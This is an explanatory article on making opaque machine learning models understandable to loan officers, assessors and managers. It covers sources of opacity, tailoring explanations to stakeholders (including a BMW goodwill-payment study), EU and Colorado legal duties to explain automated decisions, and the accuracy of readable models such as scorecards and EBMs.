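# Explaining Complex Machine Learning Decisions to Experts and Managers

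## Why an accurate model can be hard to understand

Banks, employers and public agencies use machine learning models to help decide who gets a loan, who gets an interview and whose file an investigator opens. A machine learning model is a rule that turns facts about a case into a prediction. A computer program, rather than a person, finds the rule by searching through past cases. These models often predict well, but many are opaque, meaning that a person cannot follow how the inputs lead to the output, because the rule is too complex or its owner keeps it secret.

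Explainable AI (XAI) is a field of research that tries to make complex machine learning models understandable. Much of it aims to help domain experts, such as loan officers, recruiters and doctors, who are skilled in making the decision itself but usually have no training in machine learning. Managers who are responsible for those decisions need different things from an explanation than experts do, but both face the same difficulty, which starts with how a model learns its rule.

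### Learning a rule from past cases

A lender that wants to predict default (a borrower's failure to repay) starts with records of old loans, which show what it knew on the day of each application and what happened to the loan. A training program searches for a rule whose predictions match those outcomes as closely as possible. Engineers then test the rule on records held back from the search, because a rule can do well on familiar cases by memorising them. They call the rule accurate if it also does well on the held-back records.

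This procedure selects rules only by the size of their error. If a rule with ten thousand interacting conditions predicts slightly better than a short formula that a person can follow, the procedure selects the longer rule. Engineers who want a readable rule have to restrict the search to simple rules from the start, as Molnar explains in *Methods Overview* (2025), a guide to the field's techniques.

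An invented lender makes the problem concrete. Its model predicts default from three yes/no facts about an applicant: high debt (D), a missed payment in the past year (M) and a new job (N). The lender refuses anyone whose predicted risk is above 20%. These are all the outputs the model can give:

| High debt (D) | Missed payment (M) | New job (N) | Predicted risk | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
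| no | no | no | 5% | approve |
| yes | no | no | 10% | approve |
| no | yes | no | 15% | approve |
| no | no | yes | 7% | approve |
| yes | yes | no | 30% | decline |
| yes | no | yes | 12% | approve |
| no | yes | yes | 17% | approve |
| yes | yes | yes | 32% | decline |

One applicant has high debt, a missed payment and a new job. The loan officer handling the case does not have the table and sees only "32%, decline" on the screen.

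Anyone with the table could answer most of what the officer might ask. But there is no single answer to how much high debt adds to the risk, because that depends on what else is in the applicant's file. High debt adds 5 percentage points for an applicant with no missed payment (from 5% to 10%) and 15 points for an applicant with one (from 15% to 30%).

Real models have too many inputs for anyone to understand them from a table of every possible input and its output. Thirty yes/no facts would need more than a billion rows, and a credit file also contains amounts and dates. A person would have to read the rule that produces the outputs instead, and whether they can do that depends on what kind of rule the training program was designed to find.

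### Boosted trees, neural networks and language models

A small decision tree is easy to read because an officer can trace the steps that lead to a prediction. The tree checks one fact about the applicant, and the result determines what it checks next, until it reaches a prediction.

Boosted-tree models are also made of decision trees. The training program builds a small tree, then a second tree to correct the first one's errors. A third tree corrects the errors that remain, and there may be hundreds of trees in all. To score an applicant, the program runs the applicant's data through every tree and adds up the results. A person can still read any one of the trees, but it doesn't mean much alone, because it corrects the sum of all the trees before it. Lenders and insurers use this technique widely. *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024), a survey of 118 firms by the Bank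 of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, found that gradient boosting (the standard way of building such models) accounted for 32% of all reported uses of AI, more than any other type of model.

Researchers have long treated a single tree as readable and a large collection of trees as opaque, mostly on intuition. In *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?*, Bassan, Amir and colleagues (2025) examine this intuition mathematically, by analyzing how much computation it takes to answer questions about a model. For example, a computer can quickly find the smallest set of inputs whose change could flip a single tree's decision. For a collection of trees that vote, the same problem is NP-complete, which means that nobody knows a method that stays fast as the collection grows, and most computer scientists believe that none exists. The problem stays hard even when every tree is tiny, though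 reducing the number of trees does help. Collections of weighted sums are worse than collections of trees, since combining just two weighted sums makes the questions hard.

These results describe how much computation an explanation takes in the worst case. A particular lender's model may be easier to explain than the worst case, and a loan officer may still not understand an answer that a computer finds in a second. If the field's standard assumptions hold, the proofs do rule out a general method that would make every large collection of trees as easy to explain as one tree.

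A neural network is harder to read than boosted trees because it isn't built from questions. It turns the applicant's details into numbers, multiplies them by other numbers called weights, adds up the products, applies a simple nonlinear function to each sum, and passes the results to another layer that does the same. Training adjusts the weights a little at a time to reduce the error. A single prediction can take millions of multiplications, and Molnar sees no chance of a person following them all. An engineer can inspect any one multiplication, but a single weight usually doesn't stand for anything a loan officer would recognise, such as debt or a missed payment.

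Language models, the systems behind chatbots, are very large neural networks that learn by predicting the next piece of text in enormous collections of writing. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) says the largest have hundreds of billions or trillions of parameters (the weights and other adjustable numbers), and argues that even full access to them may not reveal what caused a particular output. A lender or recruiter who gives such a model a whole letter or CV also no longer has a short list of inputs like D, M and N to ask about.

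The people who build a model can also fail to understand how training produced its rule. *How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) calls this "learning opacity" and separates it from "prediction opacity", which concerns the finished rule. It compares neural networks in training to complex systems in nature, where small differences at the start can have large effects later, parts feed back on one another, and the effect of each part depends on its surroundings. For a manager, this means that an accurate model may be one of several that the same data would support. Molnar notes that models with similar performance often have different interpretations, so an explanation of why one model works may not apply to the model that replaces it.

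### Secrecy, lack of training and complexity

The loan officer in the example cannot follow a model with only eight possible outputs, so complexity is not the only obstacle. Jenna Burrell's 2016 article *How the Machine "Thinks"* separates three sources of opacity that people tend to confuse.

The simplest reason is secrecy. A company or state agency could disclose the model's rule but chooses not to. Cofone and Strandburg (2026), in *Algorithmic Opacity as a Principal-Agent Problem*, examine the two usual justifications for this, that the model is a trade secret and that applicants would game it if they knew how it worked. They accept that both can be genuine, but point out that both are also convenient for an organisation that wants to hide a poor or biased model. They argue that regulators can usually require the organisation to disclose, for example, what kind of training data it used,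 without much risk of gaming or lost innovation.

Burrell uses "technical illiteracy" to describe cases where the rule is available, but the person looking at it lacks the training to read code or statistics. This is normal for a domain expert, and no more a failing than most data scientists' inability to underwrite a mortgage.

A model can be too complex for even its builders to understand. Burrell, quoted in *Data over dialogue* (2025) on medical AI, describes a mismatch between mathematical optimisation over very many inputs and "the demands of human-scale reasoning". Skill helps, but *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems* (2026) observes that people who could in principle understand a system may fail in practice, because it has more connections and weights than anyone could examine.

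One model can be opaque to different people for different reasons. Suppose the lender buys a boosted-tree model from a supplier that will not reveal how the model works. The supplier's engineers face only the model's complexity. The lender's data scientists face both complexity and secrecy, and the loan officer faces both of those plus a lack of training. A statistics course for the officer would address only one of these three obstacles.

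*The What, the Why, and the How of Artificial Explanations* (2018) concludes that explanation methods can address lack of training and complexity, but that secrecy is hard to solve and some organisations may not want it solved. This seems broadly right, with two qualifications. First, a method usually gives a simplified or partial account of a complex model, and the model itself stays as complex as before. Second, secrecy does not rule out explanation entirely, because many methods work by changing the inputs and observing the output, without looking inside the model. If the lender let the loan officer submit made-up applications, eight would be enough to reconstruct the whole table. A model with thirty yes/no inputs would need over a billion, so the officer would have to settle for a sample. Without permission to submit any, the officer needs a change in the contract, the law or the employer's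 policy, which no explanation method can replace.

Complexity is also partly a choice. Cofone and Strandburg stress that the organisation picks the type of model and so controls how hard it will be to understand. They add that a more explainable model often performs only slightly worse, though the difference depends on the task. They conclude that nobody should take an organisation's claim of unavoidable complexity at face value.

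Surveys of British financial firms suggest that buying models from outside suppliers is a large part of why firms struggle to understand them. In 2024, 46% of the firms using or planning to use AI told the Bank of England that they only partially understood the technologies they used, mainly because the models came from outside suppliers, while 34% said they understood them completely. The Bank repeated the survey for *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026). The Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网) reports in *AI交易的3个顾虑摆在眼前，金融机构何时放权* (2026) that third parties supplied 53% of the systems that firms considered most important. Only 24% of firms said they understood these third-party systems in depth, and 81% relied mainly on the suppliers' own assurances of safety. About 100 firms completed the survey, and they rated their own understanding. The questions also differed between the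 two years, so the 34% and 24% figures do not show a trend. Firms have little reason to understate their understanding, so it could well be worse than they reported.

In evidence to the UK Parliament, Tom Mutton of the Bank of England named the complexity and opacity of some models as one concern and management's understanding of them as another, particularly where third parties provide the models. A firm could fix its managers' lack of understanding without making the model less complex or opaque, for instance by demanding better documentation from its supplier.

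Systems can also be opaque because there are too many to review. Burrell argues that each form of opacity needs its own remedy, and *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) extends that argument to AI regulation. One of its cases is the US Food and Drug Administration, where more than 1,250 devices exceed the capacity to review them. A bank with dozens of models may have the same problem on a smaller scale, even if a reviewer with enough time could understand each one.

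### What it means to explain a model

An explanation can cover one decision or the whole model. The applicant wants to know why this application came out at 32%, while a manager is more likely to ask how the model treats debt in general. Technical writers call the first kind of explanation local and the second global, and a good answer to one question can be a bad answer to the other. For example, if all the combinations in the table were equally common, high debt would add 10 points of risk on average. That average is correct for the model but wrong for every applicant, because high debt adds 5 points for some and 15 for others.

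An organisation can also get an explanation in two ways. It can use a readable model, one simple enough for a person to read the whole rule and work out its output by hand. Or it can train an opaque model and then apply a separate method to explain the output after the fact ("post hoc" in the literature). An after-the-fact explanation can be wrong about the model because a separate method produces it, whereas a readable model's explanation is the rule itself. Molnar describes some of the most popular after-the-fact methods as a kind of model themselves, and doubts that they are suitable for justifying high-stakes decisions.

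A decision tree is readable with four questions but not with four thousand, so whether a model is readable depends on its size as well as its type. Molnar would reserve "entirely interpretable" for the very simplest models, if for any. The terms "interpretability" and "explainability" are also used loosely. *Inherently Interpretable Machine Learning* (Zschech, Weinzierl and Kraus, 2026) collects their published definitions in an appendix, and one of the sources it quotes calls the two terms closely related and notes that machine learning researchers mostly use "interpretability".

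Understanding a model is also different from trusting it. A loan officer who understands a model can roughly predict what it would do with a different applicant and where it is likely to go wrong. An officer who trusts it is willing to act on its output. A manager may reasonably trust a model that nobody understands if it has done well in validation, which tests its accuracy, stability and fairness on data. An officer may understand a simple rule perfectly but distrust it because it leaves out something important, such as the reason for a missed payment.

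Explanations can raise trust without improving understanding. Simkute (2024), in *Reimagining explainability in expert contexts*, a doctoral thesis that combines reviews of earlier research with a study of scientists and software developers, finds that experts facing opaque systems tend to either rely on them too much or refuse to use them. Explanations do not reliably correct this. The thesis cites earlier evidence that they can make a system seem more transparent than it is and nudge people to follow it instead of their own expertise. The loan officer, for example, might find "32%, decline: high debt" more informative than "32%, decline" and still not know that the model approves an applicant with the same debt and the same new job who has not missed a payment.

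## Deciding who needs to understand what

An organisation needs to know who will use an explanation, and for what, before it can choose a good one, but many seem to skip this step. *Stakeholder-centric explanations for black-box decisions* (Haas, Hegestweiler and colleagues, 2024) cites earlier research showing that most explanation tools in use serve machine learning engineers, who use them to debug models, rather than the people the models affect.

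### From the person to the explanation

The procedure starts with a list of everyone who uses the model, checks it, answers for it or is subject to its decisions. For each person, the organisation writes down an action they have to take. It then writes the question they must answer before acting, and finally the explanation that would answer it. A lender's or employer's first draft might look like this:

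| Person | Action | Question | Explanation that would answer it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loan officer or recruiter | Accept or overrule the model's recommendation on one applicant | Why this result, and has the model missed something in the file? | The facts that counted most in this case, in the language of the job, and the kinds of case where the model is unreliable |
| Model validator (a specialist who tests the model independently of its builders) | Approve, restrict or reject the model | Does it work on new cases, and for whom does it fail? | Test results for each group of applicants, the overall effect of each input, details of the training data |
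| Executive | Decide whether to use the model, and for what | How often is it wrong, what does that cost, and who deals with it? | A short account of the model's purpose, limits and errors, with a few real cases |
| Regulator | Check compliance and order changes | Did the organisation follow the law, and can it prove it? | Records that let an outsider retrace individual decisions |
| Affected person | Correct an error, contest the decision or apply again | What did they use about me, and why did they refuse me? | The data used, the main reasons in plain words, and what would have changed the result |

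The action comes first because the organisation can use it to judge whether an explanation is good enough. An explanation that never helps loan officers notice a bad recommendation is not good enough, even if they find it clear.

The five explanations are too different to merge. In the earlier example, the lender's model gives an applicant with high debt, a missed payment and a new job a 32% risk of default. A validator wants to compare all eight of the model's outputs with the share of borrowers in each group who defaulted. That comparison would be of little use to the applicant, who would rather know that without the missed payment, the predicted risk would have been 12% and the loan approved. The loan officer needs to know this too, and that the model has no information about why the applicant missed the payment. None of this shows an executive how much money the model's mistakes cost.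 A single document containing everything would be too long for an officer with a queue of applications to read, and much of it would be confidential.

IBM built a demonstration with separate screens for a bank customer, a loan officer and a data scientist, all looking at the same lending model. Hoffman, Mueller and colleagues (2023), in *Explainable AI*, describe it as a concrete example of tailoring explanations to different users, but they point out that most published lists of who needs which explanation are speculation. To get some evidence, they interviewed 18 professionals who had built or used AI or autonomous systems.

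The interviews suggest that job titles are a poor guide to what someone needs to understand. All but two of the participants had worked in more than one role, and people in the same stakeholder group could have different responsibilities. Some had to explain the system to somebody else, which takes more than understanding it well enough to use it. Participants wanted to know how a system fails and misleads as much as how it works. They also needed access to people they trusted, such as an engineer or a vendor, so some rows of the table may need to list a contact. Only about half said they always wanted explanations or needed better ones than they had. The participants were mostly scientists and former military staff, all with postgraduate degrees, and loan officers or recruiters might well answer differently, so an organisation has to ask its own staff.

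### How a car manufacturer chose its explanation

Haas and colleagues did this at BMW, for a model that helps to decide goodwill payments, which a manufacturer makes towards repairs the warranty does not cover. Dealers request a payment on a customer's behalf, and an assessor decides what share of the cost the manufacturer will pay, from 0% to 100%. An old system of fixed rules had automatically handled about half of 688,879 past requests, and people assessed the rest.

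BMW already had a boosted-tree model that recommended a share and closely matched past decisions. Staff were reluctant to rely on it because they could not audit it or see why its recommendation differed from an assessor's. These differences are hard to resolve because goodwill decisions have no correct answer to check against. The model learned from assessors' past decisions, and nobody knows how customers would have reacted to different ones. In the design Haas and colleagues proposed, the assessor and the model decide independently, and the assessor consults the explanation if their decisions differ.

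The researchers first identified the people involved, partly through focus groups, and sorted them into three groups: the assessors, the IT specialists who built and ran the model, and a mixed group of business specialists, internal auditors and managers who had to make sure it followed company policy. Before building any explanations, they surveyed 36 of these people in the one market where BMW planned to introduce the system: 16 assessors, 12 IT specialists and eight people from the mixed group.

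The survey described four kinds of explanation in non-technical language, with examples, and asked how useful each would be. They were feature attribution, which shows how much each input contributed to an output; simple rules; typical past cases; and counterfactual explanations, which state a change to the inputs that would have changed the decision.

Respondents rated attribution for individual cases (which the researchers call "local feature importance") slightly higher than the other options. The median answer among the IT specialists and the mixed group was "strongly agree" that it was useful, while every other option got a median of "agree" from every group. The assessors' median for attribution was also "agree", so the survey doesn't show that the people deciding the cases preferred it to the other options. Haas and colleagues suspect that many respondents did not fully understand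 how the methods differed.

In the second survey, respondents saw the same kind of attribution in four formats. Two were charts of how each factor moved the recommendation up or down from the model's average. The third was a plain list of the strongest factors for and against a payment. The fourth was a similar text that also compared the model's recommendation with what the dealer had asked for. The fourth was the most popular, chosen by about half of the 23 respondents and nearly two thirds of the assessors, compared with the quarter expected by chance. Only 11 assessors answered, so the range of uncertainty for their share was very wide, from 39% to 90%.

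Haas and colleagues think that text won because people without a technical background find it natural and can read it without training. It also suits assessors, who have to decide how much of a dealer's request to grant, because the winning text starts from that request. Someone who must justify a decision to a customer can reuse a sentence from the text, but would have to put a chart into words first. However, the text ranks the factors without showing how much each one counted.

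Several of the researchers' guesses were wrong. They had expected staff to favour rules, since the company already used a rule system, and they now suspect that years of working with one that had grown too large had put people off rules. They had expected managers, auditors and business specialists to want an overview of the whole model, but these groups also preferred to look at individual cases. The executive's row in the table above is a similar guess, and a firm should test it before building anything. The study is only weak evidence about executives, since it counted managers together with auditors and business specialists. It also did not survey dealers or customers, the people the researchers thought would find counterfactual explanations most attractive.

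The bigger limitation is that the surveys measured preference and trust, and nobody measured whether the explanations led to better decisions. Respondents agreed that the explanations increased their trust and that they would follow the model's suggestion because of them, but an assessor might follow a wrong suggestion for the same reason. Haas and colleagues warn of this risk and suggest monitoring whether assessors start to agree or disagree with the model too often. BMW funded the research and employed two of the five researchers.

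They tested the stability of the explanations by making tiny changes to details such as mileage and repair costs in 100 test cases. The two most important factors changed in at most 4% of cases, but the top five changed in about half. Two assessors with almost identical cars could therefore see the same main reasons but different minor ones. Assessors should know this if they pass the minor reasons on to a dealer.

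### The legal minimum across sectors

An employer or lender can't fill in the affected person's row just by surveying its own staff, because the law sets a minimum. Lending and hiring have their own rules, but several laws apply across sectors.

In the European Union, the main law on explaining automated decisions is the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 15(1)(h) entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic involved" in automated decisions about them, and about the possible consequences. This right applies mainly to decisions covered by Article 22, which are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. A lender might conclude that it doesn't have to provide this information as long as a loan officer makes the final decision.

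The EU's Court of Justice rejected part of that argument in December 2023, in case C-634/21. A bank had refused a loan to a woman with a poor score from SCHUFA, a German credit agency. When she asked how SCHUFA had calculated the score, it explained in general terms but kept the weights secret, and argued that it only supplied scores and that the bank made the decisions. The Court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it, according to *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a commentary by the law firm Arthur Cox. In the SCHUFA case, a low score led to refusal almost every time. A lender could start assessing whether the ruling applies to its own scores by counting how often its officers depart from them.

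Case C-203/22, decided on 27 February 2025, settled how much the applicant is entitled to learn, which the SCHUFA ruling had left open. A mobile phone operator had turned down a customer because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. The contract would have cost €10 a month, according to SCL's *CJEU rules that data subjects are entitled to explanations* (2025). An Austrian court had already found that Dun & Bradstreet failed to give the customer meaningful information, and the CJEU had to decide what would count as meaningful.

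The explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision, according to *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the Court of Justice of the European Union's press release on its judgment. The firm has to describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the person can tell which of their data it used and how. Handing over a complex formula is not enough. The Court suggested that it could be enough to tell the person how far different data would have led to a different result. For the applicant at 32%, the firm could say that the figure would have been 12% without the missed payment.

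According to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025), the Court also ruled that a firm can't refuse an explanation on its own judgment that it would reveal a trade secret. The firm must take the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the interests on both sides.

The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems that it classes as high-risk, including many that screen CVs or assess loan applications. It distinguishes the provider, who develops the system or puts it on the market, from the deployer, who uses it. Three of its articles concern explanation:

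- Article 13 requires providers to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions.
- Article 14 requires a design that lets people oversee the system. They must be able to understand its limits, stay alert to the danger of relying on it too much, and override it.
- Article 86 gives a person whom a decision seriously affects the right to an explanation from the deployer. It has to cover the system's role in the decision and the main elements of the decision itself, and the right applies even if a human made the final choice.

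All three were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules, and Euronews (2025) named CV analysis and loan assessment among the uses affected. The delay became law in July 2026 through the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which postpones Articles 13 and 14 to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and lending. The stated reason is that the technical standards and national authorities needed to apply the rules were not ready. The standards bodies had missed deadlines in April and August 2025, and by October 2026 they had published only one of the standards for high-risk systems, on quality management, according to European Parliament Research's regularly updated timeline, *AI Act* (2025). Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act too demanding and complains that the EU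 only bought itself time.

The rules will take longer to reach many models because the amended Article 111 exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the rules start to apply, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. A supplier that sells one copy of a scoring model before December 2027 can keep selling the same model without meeting the new requirements. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 in any case. The amendments also soften the duty to train staff, so that organisations must support their employees' AI literacy but need not guarantee any particular level.

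It is harder to tell when Article 86 starts to apply. It is outside the postponed chapter, and the amendments do not mention it. Steptoe's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter into Force* (2026), another law firm's analysis, says that duties the amendments do not address keep their original dates, which would mean that Article 86 has applied since 2 August 2026. But Article 86 covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying a system as high-risk are among those postponed. A lender could also argue that Article 111 exempts it. Until December 2027, applicants probably have a stronger claim under the GDPR, as long as the decision counts as automated.

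In the United States, Colorado made a similar retreat, replacing its 2024 AI law, the first comprehensive state law on high-risk AI, before it took effect. The replacement, the Colorado General Assembly's *Senate Bill 26-189* (2026), applies to important decisions about consumers made on or after 1 January 2027. Constangy's *That was fast! Colorado repeals and replaces 2024 AI law* (2026) describes the change as a move from broad governance duties to notice, record-keeping and human review. The new law also covers tools that only advise. The official summary, the Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* (2026), includes recommendations, rankings and scores among the covered outputs.

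Under Colorado's amended AI law, people who get an unfavourable decision can correct inaccurate data and, in some cases, have a human reconsider. EPIC, a privacy advocacy group, objects in *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* that many of the organisations likely to use AI decision tools are exempt, and that only the attorney general can enforce the law. According to Crosman's *What Colorado's amended AI law means for banks* (2026), banks will have to show customers all the data that AI used to deny them a loan or an account. This would help an applicant whose file wrongly records a missed payment, but if the file is correct, the list doesn't show which item led to the denial.

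### When the organisation bought the model

The organisation that owes an explanation often cannot give one, because it bought the model and the supplier has the evidence. The Court of Justice recognised this problem in the SCHUFA case. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, the applicant would have to ask the bank, which generally does not know how the agency calculated the score. Treating the score as a decision lets the applicant ask the agency.

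That solution works when an outside agency calculates the score, but not when the lender runs purchased software on its own applicants' data. In that case the lender decides how the data is used, so the GDPR duty falls on the lender, but the supplier may keep the training data, the test results and the rule itself. The AI Act is meant to deal with this by requiring the provider to inform the deployer under Article 13, so that the deployer can give the applicant an explanation under Article 86. If Article 86 already applies, deployers must provide explanations sixteen months before providers must give them the information to do so.

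Even a cooperative supplier may not know what to provide. Dhaini, Ondrus and Kasneci (2025), in *From Regulation to Interaction*, interviewed eight legal, compliance and technical experts about Articles 13 and 14. The experts complained that the Act does not specify what counts as transparent or interpretable. Several said that few companies have the skills to use explanation tools properly, and one called the common tools "too technical for most end-users". Some expected firms to produce superficial explanations just to satisfy the rules. The sample is small, but the Bank of England's surveys of British financial firms also point to a lack of understanding within firms that use the models.

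A buyer has the most influence before it signs the contract, so that is the time to add a table column showing who holds the evidence behind each explanation. The validator may need test results for each group of applicants and notice whenever the supplier changes the model. To explain a decision to the affected person, the lender needs a record of the inputs and a way to rerun the model with one of them changed. It also needs the supplier to respond quickly, because the GDPR normally allows one month to answer a request.

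## Choosing between a readable model and an opaque one

An organisation that builds its own model, or can choose between suppliers, may not need an opaque one. On the tabular data that lenders mostly use, readable models often predict about as well as opaque ones.

### Scorecards, rule lists and additive models

A points scorecard awards points for certain facts and adds them up. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) gives a five-item scorecard that predicts whether someone leaving prison will be arrested within three years. People gain a point for being 18 to 24 at release, lose one for being 40 or older, and gain up to three more for their arrest record. A total of 1 means a risk of 50%, and the maximum of 4 means 95.3%. A clerk could work out the score on paper, although a training program chose the items and the points. Logistic regression,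 an older statistical method, works similarly, but its weights are not whole numbers and it converts the total into a probability.

A rule list is a series of if-then rules, and the first one that fits the case decides it. Rudin's example predicts an arrest within two years for men aged 18 to 20, for anyone aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, and for anyone with more than three. It predicts no arrest for everyone else. To keep such a list short, the training program minimises

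share of cases it gets wrong + λ × number of rules

where λ is the price of an extra rule. If λ is 0.01, the program adds a rule only if that cuts the errors by at least one percentage point.

An additive model has one curve for each input and adds up the values read from them. *Navigating the Rashomon Effect* (2025) writes it as f(x) = f₁(x₁) + f₂(x₂) + f₃(x₃, x₄) + …, where the third term depends on a pair of inputs. The best-known modern version is the explainable boosting machine (EBM). *Revisiting Chebyshev Polynomial and Anisotropic RBF Models for Tabular Regression* (2026) describes how an EBM divides an input such as income into ranges and gives each range a fixed contribution, so each curve is a series of flat steps. Training builds these steps from small trees, as in a boosted-tree model, but each tree can use only one input or one chosen pair. The trees for income therefore add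 up to a single curve that a person can look at.

The invented lender's model turns out to be an additive model with one pairwise term:

**risk = 5 + 5D + 10M + 2N + 10DM**

D, M and N are 1 for yes and 0 for no. For the applicant with high debt, a missed payment and a new job, the sum is 5 + 5 + 10 + 2 + 10 = 32. The last 10 points apply only to people with both high debt and a missed payment. This one line replaces the whole table of eight outputs. (A real EBM that predicts a probability usually adds its contributions on a different scale and then converts the total, so they are not percentage points.)

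Even a one-line formula can mislead. The lender could also start from 2.5 + 10D + 15M + 2N, then add 2.5 if D and M are the same and subtract 2.5 if they differ. This gives the same eight outputs, but high debt seems to add 10 points instead of 5. *Challenges in interpretability of additive models* (2025) warns that these models allow several kinds of ambiguity and argues for restraint in calling them interpretable. An officer who reads the debt figure without the pairwise term will misjudge the effect of debt under either version.

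### Rudin's argument for readable models

Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argues that organisations should use readable models for high-stakes decisions instead of explaining opaque ones. One reason is that an after-the-fact explanation cannot match the model completely, because if it did, it could replace the model. If an explanation method matches the model 90% of the time, one explanation in ten is wrong, and the person relying on them doesn't know which.

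An explanation can also match a model's outputs but be wrong about which inputs the model uses. Journalists at ProPublica fitted a simple model to the scores of COMPAS, a commercial tool that US courts use to predict reoffending, and concluded that the scores depended on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS may not use race at all, since age and criminal history are correlated with race.

A readable model also has practical advantages. Someone who can read the rule can see what it leaves out. COMPAS ignores the seriousness of the current crime, and Rudin suspects that many judges don't know this. COMPAS also needs more than 130 entries per person, so if clerks mistype 1% of them, more than half of all forms will contain a mistake. Readability can also improve accuracy. When Rudin worked on predicting failures in New York's electricity grid, the competing algorithms differed by at most 1%, but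 reading the results and correcting the data led to much larger gains.

The point about false explanations applies mainly to simple models that imitate an opaque one. It applies less to partial statements that are exactly true, such as that the applicant's risk would have been 12% without the missed payment. Rudin objects to relying on these too, because they don't tell an officer how to weigh information from outside the file. That objection seems right, but it shows only that the statements are incomplete.

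In Rudin's best-known comparison, the rule list above predicts about as well as COMPAS on data from Broward County, Florida. Rudin acknowledges that COMPAS is secret rather than complex, and that experts designed it without machine learning. The result is therefore a good reason not to pay for a secret tool, but it doesn't show that three rules can match a well-built boosted-tree model.

Readable models have drawbacks as well. Finding the best short rule list is a hard computing problem, and people who know the domain have to help decide what counts as readable. Suppliers also have little reason to sell a rule that customers could copy onto a card.

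### Many equally good models

One theoretical reason to expect that a simple model will often do well is that very different models often predict about equally well on the same data, and a simple one may be among them. The statistician Leo Breiman noticed this pattern and called it the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of one event.

Two other models make the same eight decisions as the lender's formula. One is the rule "decline anyone with both high debt and a missed payment." The other is a scorecard that gives two points for high debt and three for a missed payment, with the lender declining applicants who score five. The formula also counts a new job against the applicant, but the other two models don't use that information.

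*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) argues that if a great many models are about equally accurate, some are probably simple. *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma* (2025) explains this by picturing all possible models as points in a space. If every complex model has a simple one close by, a large enough region of good models must contain simple ones.

In lending, many models may perform about equally well because the outcomes are noisy. Whether someone defaults depends partly on later illness or job loss, which no application form records. *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (Semenova, Chen and colleagues, 2023) explains how this noise helps simple models. Complex rules tend to fit chance patterns that will not recur, so analysts restrict the search to simpler rules, and a larger share of those perform about equally well.

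*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) points out that imitating an opaque model with a simple one tends to be harder than matching its accuracy on real outcomes. The opaque model's outputs contain no noise, so a simple imitation loses accuracy wherever it leaves out a detail. A lender that wants a simple rule should therefore train it on repayment records rather than on another model's scores. The paper also acknowledges that it is easy to construct data that very few models fit well, so the lender still has to test whether a simple model does well on its own data.

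### Accuracy on images, text and tables

Readable models do worst on images and text. What a picture shows depends on how thousands of pixels combine, which a model with one curve per pixel cannot capture. *Enhancing AI Interpretability with Localised Architectures* (2026) notes that additive models lose accuracy whenever predictions depend mainly on combinations of many inputs, though they remain competitive on tables, particularly small ones. Rudin accepts that neural networks brought major gains in computer vision, but argues that engineers can make them somewhat more readable without losing accuracy. Very large input sets are a separate problem, because a model with two thousand curves is too long to read, even if it predicts well.

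Researchers usually compare models that predict yes/no outcomes by their AUC (area under the curve). For a model that predicts loan defaults, the AUC is the chance that it gives a randomly chosen borrower who defaulted a higher risk than a randomly chosen borrower who repaid. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025), in *TabArena*, tested 16 kinds of model on 51 datasets, which they chose by hand from 1,053. These are AUCs for six of the datasets:

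| What the model predicts | Linear model | EBM | Best model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious trouble repaying debts | 0.841 | 0.865 | 0.867 |
| Repayment of a home equity credit line | 0.786 | 0.799 | 0.801 |
| Default on a credit card | 0.745 | 0.784 | 0.788 |
| Whether a data scientist wants to change jobs | 0.796 | 0.801 | 0.805 |
| Whether a driver accepts a coupon | 0.735 | 0.807 | 0.852 |
| Defects in software | 0.724 | 0.736 | 0.776 |

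On the three credit datasets, the EBM scored within 0.004 of the best model, which is about as much as scores varied between test samples. The linear model was up to 0.043 behind, mostly because it can fit only straight lines, not because it is readable. The coupon and software results show that an EBM can also fall well behind on tabular data. Across all 51 datasets, the ratings imply that the top-rated model would beat the EBM about 83% of the time, but they are based on how often each model wins, not by how much.

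Erickson and colleagues combined several versions of each model to get these scores, so a lender would need to check that a single EBM does as well. *Explaining Tabular Foundation Model Differences Through Meta-Features* (2026) lists newer models on the benchmark, including several neural networks that can make predictions from a lender's records without further training. The best scores may therefore be higher now.

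It is hard to know in advance which readable model to use. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (Billa, Orlandi and colleagues, 2026) compared 16 readable methods on 216 datasets. EBMs were among the best at predicting quantities, such as a price. For yes/no outcomes, such as default, no method was consistently best, and a dataset's characteristics did not reliably predict which method would do best. Methods that search for very short rules took much longer to train. The comparison left out opaque models, so it can help a lender choose between readable models but does not measure any accuracy lost by choosing a readable model over an opaque one.

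### What a difference in AUC means for a lender

*Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance* (Alcarva, 2026) reports a larger gap, using 20,000 applications to an online lender in Southern Europe. Within twelve months, 15.2% of the borrowers defaulted. Logistic regression reached an AUC of 0.734 and a neural network 0.792. Out of 1,000 random pairs of a defaulter and a repayer, the neural network would correctly order about 58 more than logistic regression.

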